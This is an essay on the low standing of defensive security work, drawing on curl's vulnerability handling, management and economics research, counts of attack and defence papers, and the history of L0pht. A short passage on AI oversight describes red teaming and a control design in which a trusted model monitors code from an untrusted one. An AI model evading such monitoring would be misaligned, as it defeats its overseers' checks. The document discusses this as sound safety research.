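# The status of defensive work in software security, and what it suggests for AI evaluation and oversight

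## What counts as defensive work, and how can its standing be measured?

Defensive work in software security prevents harm to computer systems. It includes looking for flaws in programs before attackers use them, repairing those flaws, and designing protections that stop attacks or catch them early. Those who do this work have long had less prestige than those who show how to break things. Companies, conference organisers and governments have since changed some of the rewards by paying for reports of flaws, crediting the finders by name and, in places, requiring firms to make repairs. A similar question of standing now arises in artificial intelligence, where some researchers test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and others work out how people can supervise them. The credit this work earns may partly determine whether able people take it up and stay in it.

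### One flaw, from report to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. The program curl is a convenient example because its developers document nearly everything they do. curl is a free tool for moving data across the internet, and other products contain its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimates in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that about thirty billion copies exist. Stenberg is also one of curl's maintainers. Maintainers are responsible for an open-source project and, often without pay, review reports and write fixes.

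On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported that a malicious server could corrupt the memory of a computer uploading a file to it. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, credits the discovery to Tong and to OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source code. Tong also supplied an exploit (a working method or program that uses a vulnerability), packaged so that the maintainers could run it themselves.

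Tong sent all this privately. Security people call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a vulnerability privately and publishes it once there has been time to fix it. Full disclosure, the older and more combative alternative, means publishing the details whether or not a fix exists.

Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how curl handles a report next. A security team, at that time seven experienced maintainers, reads it. Most reports go no further, because they describe an ordinary bug or no bug at all. If the report describes a real vulnerability, the team and the reporter agree on its severity and work out a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The team then writes a public advisory that explains the mistake, lists the affected versions and credits the reporter and the author of the patch. The team also assigns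 a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public list. In 2025 the reporter could afterwards claim a bug bounty, a payment offered to any outsider who reports a valid vulnerability.

In Tong's case the team confirmed the flaw within hours and graded it High, the second most serious of curl's four levels. It then cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six. A week before the release, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that a serious flaw existed. He withheld all details but promised early notice to operating system distributors and to customers who pay for support. On 14 October the patch, the advisory and Tong's full report came out together. The French government's computer emergency team listed the release's flaws the same day in CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026), and the operating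 system Debian shipped a corrected package. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) mentions no known attacks. The flaw had been in curl for about twenty months, since February 2025, and removing it took twenty-nine days.

A published patch protects a system only after someone installs it. CERT/CC, a long-established American centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, therefore includes the deployer, who has to install the patch, among the five roles in the process. The others are the finder, the reporter who tells the vendor, the vendor who makes or maintains the product, and a coordinator who helps the rest work together. Tong was the finder and reporter. The curl project was the vendor and did most of its own coordinating, and everyone who runs curl is a deployer. One organisation can hold several roles, and CERT/CC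 has held all five at various times.

curl has since changed part of this routine. From 26 October 2026 its maintainers have asked for reports of less serious flaws in a public tracker, because they could no longer cope with the volume in private. Writing on his blog, Stenberg concedes that attackers get a slightly longer window as a result, and hopes that strangers will share the labour.

### Finding, fixing and building

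Defensive work divides into three kinds. Finding means discovering flaws so that someone can repair them. Fixing means repairing flaws and doing the related sorting, testing and explaining. Building means designing or running protections that prevent or catch harm, including harm from undiscovered flaws.

curl's response to Tong's report included some building. The bug arose because the program kept a pointer, a note of a location in memory, after it had released that memory for other uses. For several years the developers have been replacing such pointers with identifiers that the program looks up each time it needs them. This is a little slower, but a slip of the same sort does less damage. Stenberg adds that a language with built-in memory protection would probably have avoided the mistake altogether, and that moving curl to one would be a monstrous job that brought new problems with it.

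The division is between tasks, and one person may do several. curl's vulnerability records list finders and "remediation developers" separately. For one minor flaw published on the same day as Tong's, the finders are "Luna with Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model) and Anthropic, while Stefan Eissing, a curl maintainer, wrote the fix. For another, Joshua Rogers of the security company AISLE is listed as both finder and remediation developer. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, counts thirty-five published vulnerabilities from the company, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and several dozen code changes by its staff. Fixing and building can also overlap. curl's developers fixed one memory flaw (*CVE-2026-10536*) by removing the feature that contained it.

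Finding is hard to classify because it uses an attacker's skills for a defender's purpose. Tong's exploit would have been just as useful to a thief. Security people freely call this kind of research "offensive", but the word can describe a skill or an aim, and the two often differ. Bratus, Arce and colleagues (2014) point out in *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks* that an exploit, a program that hides an intruder and a protective module may all use the same technique to insert their own code into other software. Their example is BlackIce Defender, the first firewall for Windows, which inserted itself into the core of the operating system by a method that the makers of many intruders' tools later rediscovered.

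Bratus and colleagues go further and endorse the slogan "Defense is offense's child", though they were writing an opinion piece in defence of their own specialism. The technical point doesn't depend on the slogan, but it does explain a legal difficulty. In 2013 an international export-control agreement defined "intrusion software" in terms that, on Bratus and colleagues' reading, also fit the ordinary tools programmers use to inspect a running program. Legislators trying to ban malicious uses of a skill can easily ban the skill itself. Researchers who test other people's systems therefore want safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban those who test in good faith within stated rules.

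The same ambiguity applies to the term "red team". A red team simulates attackers, while a "blue team" defends. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. Prussian officers moved both sets of pieces. A modern red team likewise works for the defenders, using attackers' skills to improve the defence.

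The complaint that security honours offence over defence could mean that the field admires people who do harm more than people who prevent it, or that, among those who prevent harm, it admires finders more than fixers and builders. If the winner of a prize for a brilliant exploit reported the flaw and waited for the patch, the prize is decent evidence for the second meaning but rather poor evidence for the first.

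### Where AI work fits

Here, "AI flaw" means any behaviour of an AI system that creates a risk, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. A chatbot that volunteers dangerous medical advice has a flaw even if nobody has attacked it.

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves, including whether it is dangerous. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a system fails half the time. Evaluation belongs mostly with finding, but the fit is loose because a high score shows an ability that may be exactly what the developer wanted, and somebody still has to judge whether it is dangerous.

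AI red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its flaws, is a closer match. In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest such exercise up to then.

Oversight research is the study of how people can supervise, monitor and correct AI systems, including ones more capable than their supervisors. In one well-known design, from Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues' *AI Control* (2023), a weaker model that the developers trust reads code written by a stronger model that they don't trust, and passes the most suspicious pieces to human reviewers. This counts as building because the monitor is meant to catch harm, whichever flaw produces it.

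Evaluation, red teaming and oversight research do not include repair. When a tester shows that a model will help with something it should refuse, the repair is usually more training, a filter around the model or a limit on its use, and the developer's own staff normally carry it out. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a exercise done for show unless an organisation tracks what the testers find, repairs it and checks that the repair causes no new problems. They also want a dedicated blue team to work alongside the red team. An effort to raise the standing of evaluation, red teaming and oversight research could therefore succeed completely without raising the standing of the people who do the repairs.

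### Prestige, talent, pay and headcount

"Standing" covers prestige, talent, pay and headcount, each of which needs separate evidence. Prestige here means whom people in a field admire, and talent means who enters the work and who stays in it.

Headcount, pay and admiration can change independently. A law that requires firms to employ auditors raises the number of auditors whether or not anyone admires them. High pay can attract people to work that nobody boasts about, and people can also be drawn to unpaid work because it is admired.

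curl ran something close to an experiment on this in July 2026, when its maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month in order to recover. On his blog Stenberg could not recall a single negative comment, and several other projects followed the example. The maintainers had promised that paying customers would keep their support throughout, which gave any nervous company a reason to buy a contract. None did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. They may also have assumed that the free work would resume, as it did. Either way the goodwill was real and brought in no money. Headcount was no better matched to need: he describes an almost unlimited supply of people who can find problems in a project, and a small number of overloaded maintainers to receive them.

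The evidence on standing comes mostly from prizes, conference places, papers, named credit, wages and job numbers. Prizes are the most direct sign of prestige, since a jury of peers has to say whom it admires. But juries award few prizes, and only for work that fits a category, so a repair can't win if no category covers repairs. Conference programmes show what organisers think an audience wants to hear, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many talks of each kind were proposed. A programme may have few defensive talks because the organisers are biased against defenders or because few defenders offered to speak.

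Published papers reflect what academic reviewers value but leave out most work done outside academia. Bratus and colleagues complained in 2014 that academics unfamiliar with exploitation struggled to grasp the impact of a paper about an attack, and they credited hackers with major advances that universities and companies adopted only later. Paper counts from those years probably understate how highly the wider field regarded attack research. They are even less informative about work on fixes, because good patches seldom lead to papers.

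Wages and job numbers measure demand better than they measure prestige. A high wage may reflect scarce skills, a profitable employer or the need to compensate people for dull or thankless work, so well-paid work can still have low prestige. Both figures leave out volunteers, a serious omission in open-source software. A job title such as "security engineer" can also cover any mix of finding, fixing and building.

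Talent is the hardest to observe. The ideal evidence would follow capable people who had other offers and record what they chose and how long they stayed. Most available figures are cruder. For example, Stenberg reports that the curl release of June 2026 had 102 contributors, 69 of them new, but these figures don't show how good the newcomers were or whether they came back.

Anyone can count named credit, such as a finder's name on a CVE entry, and companies do. In June 2026 AISLE (2026) advertised six new CVEs in curl as more than twice the tally of its nearest AI rival. But the count depends on who does the counting. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl an automated message announcing 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three to be not bugs. The remaining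 one had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had also begun to require more of a report before calling it a vulnerability, so a finder's total from late 2026 is not comparable with one from the spring.

People can also care about credit after a flaw has been fixed. In December 2025 someone reported an error in how curl checked a website's identity. The maintainers fixed it on 8 December but judged it too unlikely to cause harm to deserve a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which runs the CVE list. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons in February, May and June. Stenberg publicly wondered why the number was so important but declined to speculate. MITRE refused to assign one on 24 June 2026, more than six months after the patch.

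## Why does preventing harm earn less credit than finding a way to cause it?

Preventing harm earns less credit partly because successful prevention leaves nothing to see. This is true outside computing too, and the fullest account of its consequences comes from factories.

### Harm that never happens

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), the management researchers Repenning and Sterman tried to explain why so few companies benefit from quality programmes that demonstrably work. They drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from oil to semiconductors, and took their title from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

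In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, roughly the usable output per hour. Capability grows slowly when people spend time on improvement and declines when they don't, because machines wear and procedures go out of date. Managers compare output with a target, and when it falls short they can respond in two ways.

Managers can press people to work harder, which raises output at once (the "Work Harder" loop), or have them maintain the machines, train, and trace defects to their causes (the "Work Smarter" loop). An hour spent on the second kind of work makes every later hour more productive, but the benefit takes months to appear in a simple process and sometimes years in a complex one such as product development. Some attempts also fail.

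Both responses draw on the same hours. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, any further pressure reduces the time they spend on improvement. Capability then falls, the shortfall grows, and managers press harder. Repenning and Sterman call this the "Reinvestment" loop. It can also work in a company's favor, since improvement frees time for more improvement, but in most of the companies they studied it made things worse. They trace this to a fourth loop, "Shortcuts". Skipping maintenance frees hours today, while the damage takes months to appear. Neglect therefore raises output before lowering it, and investment does the reverse. A company that keeps choosing the quick gain falls into what they call the capability trap, where people work harder and harder just to maintain the same output.

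Managers often fail to notice this even over time, and Repenning and Sterman use a small example to explain why. Suppose a team is six productive hours per person per week short of its target. The manager suspects slacking and applies pressure. People gain two hours by cutting out breaks and web browsing, and the other four by dropping training and process improvement. The manager can't see those cuts and observes six extra hours. The pressure appears to have worked three times as well as it did, and the suspicion of slacking seems justified. When capability falls months later, the people closest to the failure again look responsible. Workers help perpetuate the mistake by hiding problems. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would be discovered first.

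Promotions follow the same pattern. A company in the trap has frequent crises and needs people who can end them. It promotes those people, and as managers they tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that delivering programmes under duress was the way to get ahead, and that this was how the leader had risen.

Some companies have escaped this pattern. In 1991 the chemicals firm Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants were out of action more often. A team there turned a model of the problem into a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and experienced the initial drop in performance in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants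 that had not. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. One team there spent two weeks and $5,000 on a fix its members had known about for eight years, and stopped a waste of butane worth $1.5 million a year.

Nobody assigned the Du Pont plants at random, so the better-run ones may have volunteered, and the claim about promotions rests on interviews. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, but the mechanism is plausible. A member of the Du Pont team predicted its last step, that once the problems went down, the company would take people off the work and the problems would come back. Company-wide cost-cutting soon limited the programme, though not necessarily because the problems had gone down.

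The heroes in these factories are repairers, so Repenning and Sterman's account bears most directly on why a dramatic late repair earns more credit than quiet building. Applying it to people who find vulnerabilities takes one more step. A vulnerability that nobody has used is also a harm that hasn't happened, but a working exploit lets people watch the machine fail. The finder can then be credited for a visible event, even though nobody has suffered a real loss. An engineer whose redesign removed the same flaw before release has no such event to show.

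### One exploit against fifty-five quiet years

Even an attentive observer learns little about a defender's skill from the absence of a breach. Suppose that half of all defenders are skilled, and that skill cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. Then 95% of skilled defenders and 90% of unskilled ones get through a year without a breach, so one such year should raise the observer's belief that a defender is skilled from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Ten such years multiply the odds by (0.95/0.90)^10, or about 1.7, which raises the belief to only 63%.

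Suppose that half of all vulnerability researchers are skilled, and that each year 20% of the skilled and 1% of the unskilled produce a working exploit. A single exploit then raises the probability that a researcher is skilled from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. A defender would need about 55 years without an incident to provide equally strong evidence of skill.

Failure also damages a defender's reputation more than a researcher's. If a researcher produces nothing for a year, an observer's confidence that they are skilled drops from 50% to 45%. If a defender suffers a breach, it drops from 50% to 33%. A breach after ten quiet years lowers it from 63% to 46%, which is below where it started. Yet on these numbers, 40% of skilled defenders will suffer at least one breach in ten years and 35% of unskilled ones will suffer none, so observers who judge by results will often rate an unskilled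 defender above a skilled one.

The result depends on breaches being rare. If unskilled defenders suffered one every other year, a single year without a breach would raise belief in a defender's skill to 66%, and ten would make it nearly certain. Simulated attacks can provide evidence of skill faster. If skilled defenders catch 80% of them and unskilled defenders catch 40%, five catches in a row raise the belief to 97%. A red team can therefore supply the evidence that the blue team lacks, even though the two seem to compete for prestige.

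Defenders may not even know whether they have prevented harm. James Jardine, who runs a software security firm and has worked in both attack and defense, makes this point in Raywood's *Are Blue Teamers the True Heroes?*, an article for *Infosecurity* magazine. He says that someone who breaks into a database has the data to show for it, but a defender can't be sure that an intruder isn't already inside.

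The defender's task is also harder, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with a hypothetical example. Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, imagines an attacker called Paddy and a defender called Brian searching the same large product. It contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian has government backing and tests for ten million hours, ten thousand times as long. He finds about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that Paddy's is among them is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, apparently an arithmetical slip. The correct figures strengthen his argument.)

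Anderson assumes that different testers find different bugs. If Paddy and Brian used similar tools and looked in the same places, Brian would do better. Anderson also considers the possibility that only one bug in a hundred matters for security. Paddy would then need a hundred helpers, still far fewer than Brian has. Anderson considers two more promising defenses. A change to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, might remove a whole class of bugs at once, or designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. Both involve building something rather than hunting for flaws one at a time. If Anderson is roughly right, such hunting is a poor way to defend a large system, although its successes are easy to count.

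### Who pays, and who collects the credit

Employers tend to reward what they can measure, and a bonus for one task can draw effort away from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how large the bonus should be when a job combines a measurable task with an unmeasurable one. Their example is a teacher whose pupils are tested on basic skills, but whose success in encouraging higher-order thinking can't be scored. A security engineer who both finds flaws and builds protections is in a similar position.

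Call the engineer's effort on finding t₁ and on building t₂. The employer sees only a noisy measure of t₁, and pays a fixed salary plus a rate α for each unit of it. If the employer wants some of both tasks, the best rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more finding, and B₂ is the value of a little more building. The C terms describe how the engineer's personal cost of effort rises, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of building the engineer drops for each extra unit of finding. The denominator lowers the rate more when the engineer is more averse to risk (r) or the measure is noisier (σ²).

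The numerator matters most here. Suppose B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If the tasks don't compete, the numerator is 3. If each extra unit of finding displaces half a unit of building, the numerator is 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the numerator is −1, and the employer should pay no bonus for finding, even if finding can be measured perfectly. A flat salary is then better, if people will do some work without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume.

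Their other remedy is to split the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and a colleague does the rest on a steadier wage. Software security has drifted towards something like this, with outsiders paid for each flaw they find and salaried staff doing most of the building. This is a sensible way to organise pay, but the theory concerns rewards that an employer controls, and employers don't control admiration. A company can pay finders and builders the same salary and still have no say over whom a conference audience applauds. If people work partly for admiration, a flat salary removes only some of the distortion.

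In other cases the party best placed to prevent harm has little reason to do so. Anderson compares how four countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until widespread fraud forced them to act. American banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security. The difference in who paid for mistakes is an obvious possible explanation, though a comparison of four countries can't rule out others.

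Anderson takes another example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect the machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Software companies face a similar choice. Anderson argues that in a market where the first product to attract users may win nearly everything, it is rational to ship early and fix security later, while customers bear much of the cost in the meantime. A programmer who wants to delay the release for safety is therefore asking the company to spend its own money to prevent other people's losses.

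Even an organisation whose purpose is protection can get more credit for attacks than for preventing them. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have discovered a new exploit for Windows. The agency could report it to Microsoft, which would protect 250 million Americans, or keep it for operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency gets credit for its successful operations, but its superiors will probably never learn of the foreign operations that reporting the exploit would have stopped.

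Governments face the same problem with floods and hurricanes, and researchers have estimated its size. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in some 3,000 American counties with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. If relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

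Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run, after allowing for interest and the gradual decay of the protection. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average over past projects, so if governments do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage.

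Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason they overlooked such valuable work. Healy and Malhotra found more support for a different explanation. Voters rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments. Relief spent on collective purposes, such as clearing debris, earned no more votes than preparedness did. A patch, like a flood defence, makes millions of people slightly safer without giving any of them something they would notice receiving.

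But voters may care more about prevention than this suggests. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In a separate national survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found the public equally interested in prevention and relief.

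It is easy to approve of prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real ballots. They found that voters had passed 82% of state referendums on disaster preparedness, against 75% of comparable referendums in general. Only eleven referendums were about disaster preparedness, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the surveys.

I think both sets of findings can be right. Respondents to a survey question about a governor learn exactly what the governor spent on prevention. Voters in an actual election don't, but they do see relief spending, because it happens while the press is covering the disaster. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may never hear about prevention, partly because officials underrate the public's interest and don't advertise their work. If so, people are willing to reward prevention but need to be shown it. That is more encouraging for any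 attempt to raise the standing of defenders than if people were indifferent, since publicity is easier to change than values.

### Counting attack and defence papers

If the theories are right, a research field that judges work by its results should produce more attacks than defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, looked for this imbalance in research on the security of AI systems. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 review papers, two of them preprints and the rest from leading security venues, by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Another 21 surveys leaned more heavily towards attack, with an average ratio of 2.15 to 1 across the 15 for which Zhang could calculate one.

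The overall figure hides a sharp division between research communities:

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security venues together (189 attack, 90 defence) | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| AI venues together (332 attack, 297 defence) | 1.12 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |

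NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest general machine learning conferences, publish more work on defence than on attack. Computer vision conferences strongly favour attack, which Zhang attributes to the field's long interest in adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a model misreads them. The ratio varies so much between conferences on related subjects that the difficulty of defence can't fully explain it. The habits of each community presumably matter too.

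Zhang explains the imbalance by comparing what attack and defence papers have to show. An attack paper has to show that one system fails under some conditions, which may favour the attacker. Some attacks that reconstruct private training data, for example, work best when the model learns from one item at a time. A defence paper has to show that a method survives many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the model slower or less useful. A later paper may then break the defence, whereas an old attack can keep its reputation as a discovery about how models work long after it has stopped working.

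The numbers are less solid than the explanation. Zhang counted only papers cited in reviews of the field, and a review's topic largely determines its balance of attack and defence papers. A review of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. A review of certified robustness, which means mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter a model's answer, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Across all 16 bibliographies, with duplicates included, the ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40 to 1. Dropping the first of these two reviews lowers it to 1.10, dropping the second raises it to 1.92, and dropping both gives 1.51. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in every case, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on which reviews happen to exist.

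Sorting the papers also requires judgement. Zhang counts tools that defeat facial recognition as attacks, because they work by making a system fail. Someone who uses one to avoid surveillance would call it a defence. Nobody knows how many papers of each kind the conferences rejected, so we can't tell from the ratios whether reviewers prefer attacks or researchers simply submit more of them.

Zhang considers two objections to the call for more defence research. The first is that a field has to map the attacks before it can defend against them, and that defences built too early may give false comfort. Zhang accepts this for new areas. But the gap in the reviews' citations opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. By then some of the same attacks had been studied for years, and one would expect a temporary phase of exploration to be ending. The gap narrows after 2022, probably because reviews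 are slow to cite recent work. The argument from timing is a fair reply for adversarial examples but a weaker one for language models, because each new kind of product can be attacked in new ways.

The other objection is that the shortage lies in deployment. Organisations leave many published defences unused because they cost too much, slow the system down or require new hardware. Companies may also use defences they never publish, which a count of papers would miss. Zhang accepts much of this and widens the proposal to include engineering and maintenance, but replies that private defences don't add to what the field knows. I think this is the more serious objection. If it is correct, paying academics to write more defence papers would improve the ratio but protect hardly anyone. Zhang does not say which incentives would work better.

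### A shortage of prestige or of people?

Practitioners describe the same ranking. Jardine says people who can test or hack have much more status than those who concentrate on defence. Quentyn Taylor, head of information security at Canon Europe and a defender for 18 years, complains in Raywood's article that the profession venerates people who claim they can break into a company in ten minutes. He would like defenders to have awards like the hackers' own. Joshua Goldfarb, who once ran analysis for the US government's computer emergency team, makes a similar complaint in SecurityWeek's *Hacking is Sexy, But Defending is the Grown-up Thing To Do*. He says he has lost count of the conferences that celebrate hacking, and asks where the ones for defenders are.

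Most of these people are defenders who think defenders deserve more praise, so their opinions should carry somewhat less weight. Wendy Nather, a security adviser at Duo Security, rejects the idea of a contest between attackers and defenders altogether. She tells Raywood that most corporate security consists of working out with colleagues how to build something well, and that the language of red and blue teams makes it sound like a match.

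PentesterLab's *Pentester vs. Security Researcher* (2025) is more telling because it comes from the offensive side. The blog post, by the founder of a company that trains people to break into systems, describes a ranking that many in the trade imagine. Penetration testers, whom clients hire to break into their systems, are at the bottom, red teamers are next, and researchers who discover new flaws are at the top. The post calls this ranking mistaken and partly blames conferences that prefer novel research to practical assessments.

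The ladder suggests that security people don't simply admire destruction, since penetration testers break into things all week and still rank low. The researcher's work is also novel, and the result usually has one person's name on it. This fits Zhang's finding that defence papers are well cited at general machine learning conferences, which also prize novelty, because a new defensive method can be as original as an attack. Routine work lacks that originality, whether it is defence or attack.

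Many people work in defence even though it earns less credit. Keirsten Brager, a security lead at the power company Entergy, points out in Raywood's article that celebrity hackers are a small part of the industry. Employers need far more people who can respond to incidents, understand regulations and run a security programme. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 information security analysts in 2024. They mainly protect their employers' systems, although some also simulate attacks. Their median pay that May was about $125,000, two and a half times the median for all American workers, and the bureau expected their numbers to grow by 29% over the next decade. ISC2, an association that certifies security staff, put the worldwide security workforce at 5.5 million in 2024, but did not separate attackers from defenders.

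Employers pay well for defence, so ordinary corporate security seems to lack prestige rather than people. The figures cover only paid work, however, and can't show whether the ablest recruits choose defence. A bank that loses money when thieves break in has a reason to employ defenders whether or not anyone admires them. Nobody has quite the same reason to employ the people who maintain a free library used in other companies' products. When curl's maintainers stopped taking reports for a month, for example, they sold no support contracts. A lack of prestige may well lead to a shortage of people in this kind of work, because admiration is a large part of what the work offers.

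## How did people who break software become respected professionals?

In the early 1990s, talented hackers could win other hackers' admiration but could rarely mention their talent in a job application. By the early 2000s, Microsoft was hiring people who had spent years embarrassing it. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), which draws on archives and dozens of interviews, argues that hackers brought about much of this change themselves, by publishing what they found and by changing the public's idea of hackers. A reviewer on the Shostack + Friends Blog who was present for much of this history had only a minor quibble with the account.

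### Publishing the flaws

On 5 November 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list about software vulnerabilities. The established alternative, CERT/CC, vetted reports and issued rather vague advisories. Bugtraq had no moderator at first, so anyone could post full details immediately. The first archived post was about a recent CERT/CC advisory, and the first reply thanked the poster for leaving out the "legal noise".

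Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, that administrators could protect their systems once they had the details, and that publicity forced vendors to act. Opponents replied that it armed attackers and that the pressure on vendors amounted to extortion. *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's report, notes that people writing from NASA and university addresses discussed the same posts as hackers writing from domains such as crimelab.com. A hacker could therefore earn the trust of future employers before having a job in security. Some hackers dropped their pseudonyms for this reason. One told the researchers about wanting to work in the industry and claim past achievements under a real name.

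In the early 2000s, an "anti-security" movement within the underground objected, holding that only underground hackers should know about exploits. Some of its members broke into the computers of hackers who had turned professional, and they did this so often that professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage.

### L0pht against Microsoft

The best-known group of hackers to become respected professionals was L0pht, founded in Boston in 1992. According to *LOpht in Transition* (Fitzgerald, 2007), it began when the wife of a hacker called Brian Oblivion wanted his computers out of the bathroom and offered space in the loft where she made hats. The seven or eight members had ordinary jobs, some as programmers and some in computer shops, and at night they tried to break commercial products. They used pseudonyms partly because they feared their employers would sack them. They also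 supported gatherings at a Boston bar where anyone who revealed a new vulnerability got a free beer.

L0pht at first reported flaws privately. According to *In 1998, these hackers said the Internet would become a security disaster*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports sent to official addresses usually disappeared, especially at Microsoft, or the company asked whether anybody else knew. Alerts on L0pht's own website worked better, because technology journalists read them and companies then had to respond. Attackers also read the alerts and could use a flaw before a patch existed, though nobody knows how many break-ins the alerts assisted. Joe Grand, L0pht's youngest member, recalled that the group assumed other people probably already knew about the flaws.

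One of L0pht's targets was the way Windows stored passwords. A password could have up to 14 characters, but Windows stored it as two separate halves of seven, so an attacker who obtained the stored version could guess each half on its own. A password of 14 random letters, ignoring capitals, has 26^14 possibilities, or about 6.5 × 10^19. Searching the halves separately takes at most 2 × 26^7 guesses, or about 16 billion, which is four billion times fewer. If the password had seven characters or fewer, Windows also stored a recognisable string for the empty half, which showed an attacker that the password was short. Peiter Zatko, L0pht's most public member, known as Mudge, recited that string at a hacker conference in August 1997 and proposed having it tattooed across his forehead.

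Vendors often dismissed such findings as theoretical. L0pht's slogan was "make the theoretical practical", and Zatko and Chris Wysopal did so with L0phtCrack, a program that recovered Windows passwords from their stored form. In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, Wysopal describes the first version as a demonstration meant to persuade Microsoft to improve its system, which Microsoft took another five years to do. Meanwhile, L0pht sold the program to administrators who wanted to find weak passwords on their own networks. The price rose from $50 to $500, and the buyers included the US government's auditors.

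Thieves could use L0phtCrack too, so its makers didn't fit the existing labels of "white hat", for hackers who helped vendors, and "black hat", for those who broke in for gain. Wysopal credits L0pht with coining "grey hat" for people who meant well but would not rule out building a tool that others could misuse. Journalists and employers could use the label to describe such people without calling them criminals.

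L0pht and its allies also courted the press. Coleman's summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* (2021) lists this among the ways hackers gained legitimacy, along with the grey-hat label, sensational tools and attacks on Microsoft's record. An allied group, Cult of the Dead Cow, had the slogan "Global domination through media saturation". It released Back Orifice, which let even unskilled people control someone else's Windows computer remotely. When Microsoft complained, a member replied that the public could decide between the group and the company.

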